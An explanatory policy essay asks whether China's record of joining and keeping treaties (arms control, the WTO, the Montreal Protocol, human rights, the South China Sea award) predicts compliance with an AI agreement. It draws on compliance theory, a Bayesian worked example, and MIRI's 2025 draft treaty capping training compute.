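# China's record of joining and complying with international agreements as evidence for AI treaties

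## What is being asked of China's treaty record

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are American or Chinese, so an international limit on such systems would do little unless both governments joined. Nobody knows whether China would accept a limit and keep to it. People who debate this therefore look at China's conduct on older agreements: its refusal to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms limits, its halt to nuclear test explosions, its disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas, that scientists detected over East Asia and that later fell.

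Some argue that China would not keep an AI agreement because it has not kept others. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, calls China's record of abiding by arms control commitments "poor" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, but he names no commitment that China broke. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, writing that Beijing "intends to cheat". Their arms control examples are Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union. On China itself, they make a general charge about trade agreements and cite an essay on the American telecoms industry as the example.

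The other camp answers that China has kept many agreements and would keep an AI treaty that served its interests. The camps disagree less on that last point than their tone suggests, because Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to follow its interests, though they think those interests favour cheating. Neither camp usually asks which parts of the record are relevant to which kind of AI agreement.

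### Terms

*Joining* an agreement means signing and ratifying it, with or without reservations (formal statements by which a state exempts itself from a clause). China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996 but has never ratified it, so it has not joined it in this sense. The United States is in the same position, and the treaty is not in force.

*Compliance* is behaviour that matches what the agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. If a factory gives up a banned chemical only because its customers have found a cheaper one, its country complies as fully as a country that uses the police to enforce the ban. *Depth* is how far an agreement makes a state act differently from how it would have acted without it. A landlocked country that promises never to build aircraft carriers will keep its promise, but that isn't evidence of how it would treat a promise that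 required it to change its behaviour.

*Transparency* is a state's own disclosure, true or false, of its forces, production or activities, such as the lists of capital ships that the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave one another. *Verification* is how other parties check compliance. American and Russian inspectors, for example, visited each other's missile bases under the START I treaty of 1991. *Remote detection* is checking from outside a country's territory without its consent, for example by air sampling, seismometer or satellite. A seismic station in a neighbouring state can record an underground explosion in China.

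A *moratorium* is a government's declared halt to an activity when no treaty in force requires it to stop. China has one on nuclear test explosions. A government can end its moratorium whenever it wants.

### What an AI agreement could ask

Proposals for AI agreements with China differ widely in what they would require of governments. A few involve no agreement. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), for example, proposes that American and Chinese specialists exchange technical practices without negotiating anything. The mildest obligation would be to notify the other side of serious AI incidents, which would not restrict what either country builds. The United States has proposed such a mechanism for some incidents that involve national security, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different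 from America’s*.

Governments could also promise to keep people in charge of decisions to use weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons (Sandia National Laboratories, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2025). McGuire doubts that this promise will extend to other military capabilities, because he sees none in which either government would willingly forgo AI. If neither government wanted AI to control its nuclear weapons in the first place, the promise is shallow, even if both keep it.

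A duty to test models before release would affect how companies work. Chinese authorities already register and approve models before the public can use them. But Chinese law does not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, and only five of the country's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. An agreement on testing would also have to settle who runs the tests. Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, but neither Chinese nor American rules give independent evaluators a continuing presence inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

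A cap on training compute would be more demanding still, because it would forbid companies to build certain systems at all. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The most demanding agreement would require governments to halt all work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, and to ban the research as well as the product.

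How much a state gives up under an agreement has little to do with how easily others can check its compliance. Reporting incidents is a very small concession, but a government that hides a laboratory accident may never be caught. To check the promise about nuclear weapons, foreigners would have to read the software of a nuclear command system, which no government is likely to allow. A compute cap would be a much larger concession, but large training runs need large data centers, which analysts can find on satellite images.

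### The 2025 proposal to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest version of the most demanding agreement. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. It contains fifteen draft treaty articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The articles would limit AI training, chips and research.

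Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer's government would have to hand over the training code in advance and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would have no oversight. The proposal limits compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, though Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit those abilities directly.

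The proposed cap is lower than the amount of compute companies had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the cap. China would have to forbid its companies from repeating work they had already published, and the United States would have to do the same to companies that were further ahead. Probably few agreements in either country's history have required such a large change in behavior.

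Nobody could enforce the limits on training without knowing where the chips were. The draft therefore covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days each government would have to find every such cluster on its territory, gather the chips into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. Checks inside the facilities would be continuous and could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared workloads to verify the declarations.

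The difficulty is clusters that a government does not declare. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the cap, and rate how much satellite and aerial images would help foreign governments find the clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Value of satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | very useful |
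| 10,000 | 1.2 days | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | some use, not reliable |
| 100 | 117 days | none claimed |
| 16 | 2 years | none claimed |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could thus break the cap in under two weeks, and it would be too small to detect reliably in overhead images. Foreign governments would have to rely on sales records, inspections, informants and black-market monitoring. Sales records are already incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a range so wide that it shows how little outsiders know.

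The draft's research ban would restrict work on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips, because such advances could make its compute cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match a forbidden model with one twenty-seventh of the operations. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that look risky. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but they admit that a few people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

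A government that suspects a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only founding members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. An undated companion text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, keeps the same caps on training but gives the decision to a majority of a 15-seat council, where China would have one vote. The veto would presumably make the treaty easier for China to sign but harder for other countries to rely on. Even with the veto, the two-power draft would let any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project act against it, first with sanctions and as a last resort with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware.

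Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. They outline a slower route that starts with joint declarations, followed by confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and finally caps. Throughout the draft, they cite older treaties as evidence that governments can set up such mechanisms, but warn that this does not show the mechanisms would work for AI.

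### Three questions in one

The debate over an AI treaty tends to answer three questions at once: whether China would join, whether it would comply, and whether others would know if it did not. Within two sentences, McGuire writes that China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful constraints, that nobody could verify an agreement, and that China would probably not abide by it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, answered the questions together in one phrase, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", quoted in the Associated Press report *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

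Whether China joins an agreement and whether it complies are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Whether it joins depends heavily on the terms and on which other countries take part. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that in September 2024 China declined to sign a non-binding declaration on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted much the same principle in a meeting with Biden. Refusing to sign is also not a sign of bad faith, because a government has more reason to reject terms it dislikes if it intends to keep its promises than if it doesn't.

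Compliance need not be a fixed trait of a country. McGuire himself expects that China would be far more likely to keep an agreement if it feared detection and reprisal, which is hard to reconcile with treating its past conduct as a simple forecast. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, bases her case for a pact on the same idea, arguing that each side can rationally hold back without trusting the other if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

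Much therefore depends on whether others would discover a breach. The past record is flawed because it counts undiscovered breaches as compliance. A tally of promises kept and broken reflects both how China behaved and how closely others were looking, and counting more cases would not separate the two.

Sorting the record by the kind of evidence behind it separates those two. A WTO ruling establishes that a particular measure broke a particular rule, in a case that another government chose to bring. Air samples can reveal that somebody is releasing a banned gas, regardless of what is in the official reports, but not who allowed it. A leader's pledge without inspections proves only that he made it. The same sorting helps with AI because violations of different limits would leave different traces. Anyone who broke a cap on training would need chips, power lines and cooling equipment, which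 foreign governments know how to look for, while secret research might leave no trace except in the memories of the people who did it.

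## Theory: what a record of compliance can prove

Scholars of international relations have argued since the early 1990s about what it means when a country keeps a treaty. Few of their examples are Chinese, but their disagreement affects how much China's record can prove. A long list of kept agreements could reflect a habit of obeying rules, or it could mean that China only agreed to do what it would have done anyway.

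### Why governments keep treaties, and why they lapse

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, take the more hopeful view that governments tend to keep their agreements and that few breaches are deliberate. They call this an assumption, though their critics describe it as a finding, and they think nobody could verify either it or the rival claim that states break treaties whenever it suits them. They ask how one would score Iraq, which had always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. Anyone who tallies China's treaties has the same difficulty, because it is not obvious how many uneventful aviation agreements would make up for one serious breach.

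Chayes and Chayes base their assumption that states tend to comply with treaties mostly on how governments work. Ministries save time by following an existing rule instead of weighing its costs and benefits afresh. A government need not sign a treaty that harms its interests, and its departments have usually fought over the text at length before it signs. Officials also feel bound by law, or they would not take such care over the wording. The detailed evidence for this is American, though Chayes and Chayes believe that Soviet ministries worked in a broadly similar way. It does not show whether Chinese ministries do, and the argument is weaker in any country where a few leaders can overrule the bureaucracy.

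Chayes and Chayes usually attribute a state's departure from a treaty to unclear wording, weak administration or the time that large changes take. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. Some Soviet radars stood as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counted as the edge of so large a country. Weak administration matters most where a treaty regulates private firms. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut pollution it needs laws, inspectors and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries.

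How much a breach tells us about future compliance depends on its cause. If Chinese factories released CFC-11 because local inspectors could not police them, the emissions are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a limit on its own laboratories. They are stronger evidence if officials knew about the emissions and let them continue. A lost case at the WTO may also be weak evidence, since it can come from an honest dispute over an unclear rule.

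Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can survive a fair amount of cheating, much as a speed limit survives drivers who average ten miles an hour over it. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and eventually admitted that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The United States protested for years but never seriously pursued withdrawal, because one radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences. An AI agreement might have less room for cheating. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single illegal training run could be catastrophic even if every other run complied.

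### Shallow treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their treaties but deny that this proves much. Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break. Downs and colleagues imagine a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. Judging a state by its compliance requires knowing the depth of its treaties, just as judging the orchestra requires knowing how hard the music was.

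In the model used by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. Each gains if both comply but gains more if it alone cheats, and as the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying together. Each country is deterred from cheating by the prospect that the other will raise its own tariffs again for a while. With the model's numbers, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to support a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of endless retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent. A country that kept to the 5 percent cut might therefore cheat on a 40 percent one without any change in its character.

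Much of the arms control record fits this account. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze American land-based missile launchers when the United States was no longer building them. SALT II, seven years later, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. Their judgement applies to the original 1987 protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in the main substances; in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely. Depth also varies between members of the same treaty, because a ban that changes little in a country whose firms already sell substitutes may close a whole industry in a poorer one.

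The treaties from the end of the Cold War are hard to reconcile with this theory. START cut strategic nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system that would have kept those weapons no longer exists, so the treaty may have changed less than it seems. They may be right, but this reply makes their theory hard to refute, because they could explain away almost any deep treaty that works without punishment by pointing to a change in what the parties wanted.

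They are more persuasive on breaches. The Washington Naval Treaty required real sacrifices, and its parties broke it often. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000, an Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Neither vague wording nor weak administration explains a cruiser that is secretly too large.

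### Whether signing changes anything

A kept treaty would still be worth something if signing it made the government behave better. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, in which countries promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to do so than countries that had not. Von Stein used the same data, covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, to examine what governments did before they signed. Starting about four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. Other things being equal, governments in those four years already behaved like those that had signed.

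The article may therefore have selected countries that already followed its rules without changing how they behaved. The IMF contributed to this selection by usually urging members to sign only after they had lifted most or all of their restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for unmeasured causes of both signing and compliance, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect on compliance.

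Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answer that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Governments that intend to comply are more likely to sign, and signing gives them a reputation to lose if they later break their word. On this view, reforms made in preparation for signing are part of the treaty's effect. Von Stein doubts this because the share of countries with restrictions rose again about two years after signature, and a government worried about its reputation would be unlikely to reimpose restrictions so soon.

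The statistical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Simmons and Hopkins put von Stein's estimate of the effect at 13 points and trace most of the gap between 13 and 27 to technical choices, chiefly how each model handles the time since a country last imposed restrictions. They then matched between 42 and 47 signatories with non-signatories that had similar past restrictions, income, openness to foreign capital and other characteristics. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 points less likely to restrict payments. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences between the two groups.

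No such comparison is possible for one country, because nobody can observe a China that stayed out of the WTO. The best substitute is to check whether China changed its conduct before or after it signed a treaty. If the change came first, the treaty probably deserves less of the credit. Screening would still be useful to China's treaty partners, since a signature on a demanding agreement would be evidence that Beijing meant to comply. But that works only if signing has drawbacks for the signer. Chayes and Chayes think that some governments joined human rights treaties without seriously intending to carry them out.

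### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much depth and detection matter. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a country is either "reliable" or an "opportunist", with even odds before anyone looks at its record. A reliable country keeps a shallow treaty with probability 0.95 and an opportunist with probability 0.85, because neither has much reason to cheat. If the country keeps three such treaties, the probability that it is reliable becomes

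0.95<sup>3</sup> / (0.95<sup>3</sup> + 0.85<sup>3</sup>) = 0.857 / (0.857 + 0.614) ≈ 0.58.

Keeping three shallow treaties raises the probability that the country is reliable only from 50 to 58 percent. Suppose instead that it keeps one demanding treaty, which a reliable country would keep with probability 0.9 and an opportunist with probability 0.3. The probability then rises from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. It would take about ten shallow treaties to reach 75 percent, and even that overstates what they prove, because the calculation treats each one as an independent test.

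The calculation so far assumes that other countries detect every breach. Suppose instead that they detect a breach with probability *d*. The costly treaty then looks unbroken if the country kept it or if it cheated undetected. The probability of this is 1 − 0.1*d* for a reliable country and 1 − 0.7*d* for an opportunist, so a country with a clean record is reliable with probability (1 − 0.1*d*) / (2 − 0.8*d*).

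| Chance that others detect a breach | Probability that a country with a clean record is reliable |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 0% | 50% |

If a violation of the demanding treaty has a 20 percent chance of being detected, a clean record on it is weaker evidence than a clean record on three shallow treaties where any violation would be seen. Real treaties vary a great deal in how easily violations can be detected. The political scientist Dai notes that the organisation serving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) carries out routine and special inspections, but that other treaties organise their information very differently. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

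A detected breach is harder to dismiss. If others are equally likely to catch either type of country, *d* cancels out, and a breach of the costly treaty lowers the probability that the country is reliable to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 percent. But a country that breaks a rule through muddle probably does not hide it, while a deliberate cheat does. Suppose that the reliable country's breaches are all muddles and the opportunist's are all deliberate, and that others catch 80 percent of muddles but only 20 percent of deliberate breaches. The probability that a country caught in a breach is reliable is then 36 percent.

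Strong monitoring makes a clean record weaker evidence of reliability, because an opportunist that expects to be caught will comply more often. If it keeps the burdensome treaty with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3, a clean record raises the probability that the country is reliable to only 53 percent, even with perfect detection. Outsiders would learn little about the country's character, but they would learn that monitoring works, which is probably more useful to anyone designing a treaty with similar monitoring.

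A refusal to sign can also be evidence for or against a country's reliability. Suppose a reliable country refuses a treaty without inspectors 60 percent of the time, while an opportunist, which has little to lose by signing, refuses 30 percent of the time. A refusal then raises the probability that the country is reliable from 50 to 67 percent. Strict inspections could reverse this by deterring the opportunist from signing. If the opportunist then refuses 80 percent of the time and the reliable country 50 percent, a refusal lowers the probability from 50 to 38 percent.

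### Other great powers and other decades

The example assumes somebody knows how often a reliable country would keep a given treaty. In practice, the best guide is how countries in a similar position have behaved. For China, those are the other great powers, which face similar temptations and are also hard to punish.

Other great powers do not set a high standard of compliance. Under SALT I, the United States covered missile silos with opaque shelters during modification work, despite having promised not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct Soviet monitoring. Between 1974 and 1994, it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the disputes it took to the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, independently of any GATT action. It also sponsored the negotiations on the law of the sea, then rejected the resulting treaty after more than ten years of talks. If great powers all break burdensome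 rules at about the same rate, a Chinese breach does not show that China is less reliable than the others, and a critic who cites one against an AI treaty has as much reason to doubt American promises.

A fair comparison also requires scrutinizing each country equally. American law required presidents to report to Congress on arms control compliance, and their reports alleged many Soviet violations. Chayes and Chayes consider all of these debatable except the Krasnoyarsk radar. Counting the accusations would make the Soviet Union look much worse than the United States, partly because Americans compiled the list.

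Old evidence is also weaker because the country may have changed. Even good scholarship dates quickly. In 1993, Chayes and Chayes relied on a 1990 book and listed China as outside the NPT, which it had joined in 1992. Much of the record people cite comes from the 1990s, when China was far poorer and Xi Jinping, who took over the Communist Party in 2012, was not yet its leader. The two main theories disagree about what to expect from a richer and stronger China. Chayes and Chayes would expect compliance to improve, because a government with more inspectors and more money should commit fewer breaches through weak administration. Downs and colleagues would worry more, because punishment deters only if the violator loses at least as much from it as it gains by cheating, and a large economy is harder to hurt.

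Suppose, using the invented numbers, that the country that kept one costly treaty under full detection did so in the 1990s. If there is a 40 percent chance that it has since changed so much that its old record is irrelevant, the probability that it is reliable today is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50, or 65 percent, rather than 75. Old breaches also become weaker evidence. For a country that others caught breaking the treaty in the 1990s, the probability would rise from 12.5 percent to 27.5 percent.

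## Surveys of the whole record: what China joins, reserves and rejects

China has joined most of the major treaties open to it, though late. The People's Republic had no seat at the United Nations (UN) until 1971, and at times its officials denied that one body of international law bound all states. After economic reforms began in 1978, it gradually joined more than 300 multilateral treaties and 130 international organisations, according to *International Law with Chinese Characteristics* (Williams, 2020). Chinese courts began to apply the commercial treaties in disputes between private parties. The government also ratified several human rights treaties but never wrote them into domestic law in a way that lets courts use them against the state.

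### Counting treaties

The table below compares China with the United States and Russia on 17 well-known treaties. A year on its own is when the country became a full party, and Russia's entries include those of the Soviet Union. Some of the Chinese and American dates come from the University of Macau's *Multilateral Treaties* (2021) and AMP EID's *China*, which both list treaties by country.

| Treaty | China | United States | Russia |
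|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms** | | | |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1992 | 1970 | 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1984 | 1975 | 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | never signed | 1963 | 1963 |
| CTBT | signed 1996, not ratified | signed 1996, not ratified | ratified 2000, revoked 2023 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2020 | signed 2013, not ratified | never signed |
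| Mine Ban Treaty | never signed | never signed | never signed |
| **Trade** | | | |
| World Trade Organization | 2001 | 1995 | 2012 |
| **Environment** | | | |
| Montreal Protocol | 1991 | 1988 | 1988 |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | 1993 | signed 1993, not ratified | 1995 |
| Paris Agreement | 2016 | 2016; left 2020, rejoined 2021, left 2026 | 2019 |
| **Human rights** | | | |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | signed 1998, not ratified | 1992 | 1973 |
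| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 2001 | signed 1977, not ratified | 1973 |
| Convention on Discrimination against Women | 1980 | signed 1980, not ratified | 1981 |
| Convention against Torture | 1988 | 1994 | 1987 |
| International Criminal Court statute | never signed | signed 2000, not ratified | signed 2000, not ratified |
| **Sea** | | | |
| Convention on the Law of the Sea | 1996 | never signed | 1997 |

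Russia belongs to 13 of these treaties, China to 12 and the United States to 8. These totals don't show which country is the most law-abiding, since Russia has the highest and invaded Ukraine in 2022. The American total is low partly because ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, which voted the CTBT down by 51 to 48, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China's legislature is not independent enough to block the country's leaders in this way, so when China signs a treaty and leaves it unratified for decades, it is probably because its leaders are reluctant to ratify it.

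Longer lists are distorted in other ways. The SDG Index's *Percentage of UN treaties ratified* uses 60 major treaties, but includes a treaty only if at least half of the UN's members have ratified it. This rule excludes treaties that most governments find too demanding. Easy agreements can also count several times. Four amendments to the Montreal Protocol have 197 parties each, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026), so a country could score five points for one ozone agreement. The arms control part of the University of Macau list counts 13 of its 17 entries for China and 15 for the United States. Six of the 17 are one convention on conventional weapons and its protocols, and the CTBT counts for both countries although neither has ratified it.

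### How scholars have judged China's behaviour

To learn how China behaves after it joins, scholars have had to study cases in detail. Kent's *Beyond Compliance* (2007) examines China's conduct in bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the UN Committee Against Torture. According to Bath's review, the book covers security, the world economy, the atmosphere and human rights, and Kent chose China because an authoritarian state should be among the least likely to comply. Kent asked whether China implemented and enforced its obligations, and whether it supported or tried to block their purpose. *Beyond Compliance* concludes that China had generally played a constructive part since 1971, and that it often went further than its formal duties by changing its attitudes and reforming at home. However, Kent's evidence predates Xi Jinping's rule,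 and other researchers would struggle to check a judgement about a government's attitudes.

Foot and Walter's *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011) compares the two countries' "behavioural consistency", or how closely their conduct matched international norms, in five areas: limits on the use of force, the IMF's monitoring of exchange rates and economic policies, nuclear non-proliferation, climate change and financial regulation. China's consistency rose from a low level in every area except economic monitoring, where it resisted outside pressure more as its economy grew. The United States was more selective, even though it had promoted many of the norms. Domestic disputes in the United States delayed the Basel II rules on bank capital and then kept the country from applying them, while China applied Basel standards to its major banks relatively well.

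Several critics questioned the scoring. In Xia, Dai and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 18* (2012), a set of reviews of the book, the political scientist Miles Kahler objected that leaving out human rights had skewed the results in China's favour. He added that outsiders can hardly tell whether such a secretive government has really accepted a norm. Foot and Walter replied that the omission did not change their conclusions much, since American conduct on human rights is selective too. Vivian Yang, writing for Foreign Policy In Focus, asked how they could rate China's consistency high when they described considerable gaps in how it carried out financial and climate rules. Their main finding seems to be about the direction of change. In their reply to Kahler, they rated China's consistency on climate as fairly low, though it had risen.

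Foot and Walter's most important finding for an AI treaty, though it has attracted less attention, is that the strength of a norm's legal obligations and enforcement machinery made little difference to how China or the United States behaved. They think outside enforcement rarely decides what a great power does, and that when a rule affects domestic life, its fit with the government's aims at home matters more. China was comfortable with IMF monitoring for decades but turned against it in the mid-2000s, when pressure over its exchange rate began to threaten growth and social stability. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this, because in their theory states keep a shallow commitment until it becomes burdensome.

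Johnston (2019), in *China in a World of Orders*, thinks that trade, arms, human rights, the environment and information each have their own international order, so it is a mistake to ask whether China supports "the" international order. In a companion article, *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, he finds that China strongly supports the rules on sovereignty and the authority of the UN, moderately supports the trade rules, and gives least support to those on civil and political rights. He also compares China's conduct with six aims that President Clinton set for American policy in 1997. He considers China more supportive than it was then on five of them, including trade, arms control and the environment. On the sixth, human rights, he sees no overall progress in political freedoms and considerable regression under Xi. He also calls China an obvious outlier on the law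 of the sea, which was not among Clinton's aims.

Even with good data, scholars can reach different conclusions depending on how they summarize it. On an index of barriers to trade in services that Johnston cites, China lowered its barriers in 8 of 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018, raised them in 10 and left 4 unchanged. A scholar who counted sectors would conclude that China was closing its markets, but one who used the average would conclude the opposite, because nearly all the increases were small and the average barrier fell slightly.

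More recent work also finds that China's record varies by subject. Song and Yang (2023), in *China's Adherence to International Human Rights Treaties*, found that China adheres better to norms on gender equality and on economic, social and cultural rights than to the ban on torture. Evidence submitted to the UK Parliament attributes part of the variation to the many poorly coordinated Chinese actors with different interests, which fits Chayes and Chayes's view that many breaches come from weak administration. The Diplomat's *What China Wants With Global Governance* (2025) found little evidence that China challenges world order more than other powers that want to revise it, including today's United States. By that comparison, however, China's record would improve if American conduct got worse, even if China's own conduct stayed the same.

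### Accepting the rules but not the judge

China regularly joins treaties while exempting itself from the clause that would let a court decide whether it had complied. It did so with the conventions on genocide, racial discrimination, discrimination against women and torture, which otherwise let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. It also rejected a procedure in the torture convention that lets a UN committee open an inquiry into systematic torture. That second exemption may be more worrying for designers of an AI treaty, because such an inquiry is closer to an inspection than to a lawsuit.

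The habit is common among great powers. The United States has similar exemptions from the ICJ clauses in the genocide, racial discrimination and torture conventions. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance. The University of Macau list overstates the gap between China and the United States. It includes the United States in all 16 agreements on claims and dispute resolution and China in only two, dated 1900 and 1910, before the People's Republic existed. But 13 of the 16 are agreements among countries of the Americas or settlements concerning Germany after the Second World War, which China had no occasion to join.

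Trade is the large exception. The European Parliament's *China's compliance with selected fields of international law* (2021) points out that arbitration is so central to the WTO and to trade and investment agreements that members cannot avoid it. De la Rasilla and Cai (2024), in *China and International Dispute Settlement by Adjudicative and Other Means*, also see a small but notable softening of China's traditional position. China has accepted judges where membership was valuable and other countries made them a condition of joining, which gives some hope to negotiators who insist on outside checks.

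The European Parliament briefing adds that on human rights and climate change China typically limits its commitments so that it does not formally breach them. This means China keeps its promises in these areas partly because they are shallow, but it also suggests that Chinese officials expect consequences for breaking a promise, since otherwise they would sign more freely. Accusations that China has broken its commitments tend to concern national security and territory. Limits on advanced AI would probably fall under national security too, so the South China Sea and Hong Kong cases are closer precedents than the hundreds of treaties that cause no trouble.

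### The South China Sea award

China marks its claim to most of the South China Sea with a "nine-dash line" on its maps. In January 2013 the Philippines challenged this claim before an arbitration tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which both countries had ratified. UNCLOS gives a state rights to the fish, oil and gas within 200 nautical miles of its coast and its islands, but not around rocks too barren to support people. It also requires members to accept binding settlement of disputes, except on a few subjects they may exclude, such as sea boundaries and military activities. In 2006, China had excluded every subject that UNCLOS allows.

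China refused to take part. In a December 2014 position paper, it argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction for three reasons: the real dispute was over who owned the islands, which UNCLOS does not settle; the two governments had agreed to negotiate; and even if UNCLOS did apply, the case amounted to drawing a sea boundary, which China had excluded from compulsory arbitration. UNCLOS lets a tribunal decide disputes over its own jurisdiction, and the five arbitrators disagreed with China. They found that they could decide how much sea a reef's owner is entitled to without deciding who owns the reef, and that nothing in the agreements to negotiate ruled out arbitration.

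On 12 July 2016 the tribunal decided nearly every claim in the Philippines' favour. It found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to the resources inside the line, and that no feature in the Spratly Islands was large or habitable enough to generate a 200-mile zone. It also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef, and that its construction work had severely damaged coral reefs. The tribunal did not rule on who owned any island. It also declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal because it involved military activities, which China had excluded from arbitration, so the exclusions gave China a little protection.

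China declared the award null and void. As Williams notes, this directly contravenes UNCLOS, which makes such awards binding even on a party that does not take part in the case. China's conduct at sea has varied. After President Duterte of the Philippines visited Beijing in October 2016, China let Filipinos fish again at Scarborough Shoal, as the tribunal had said they were entitled to. But its coast guard has since fired water cannon at Philippine boats. In November 2024 Beijing drew baselines (the lines from which a state measures its waters) around the shoal, and in September 2025 it announced a nature reserve there.

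The Chinese government cared how its refusal looked. It published white papers and campaigned to persuade other countries that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. Williams suspects that it has left the nine-dash line vague because a precise version would plainly conflict with the law. Concern for its reputation therefore affected how China presented its claims, but did not make it give them up.

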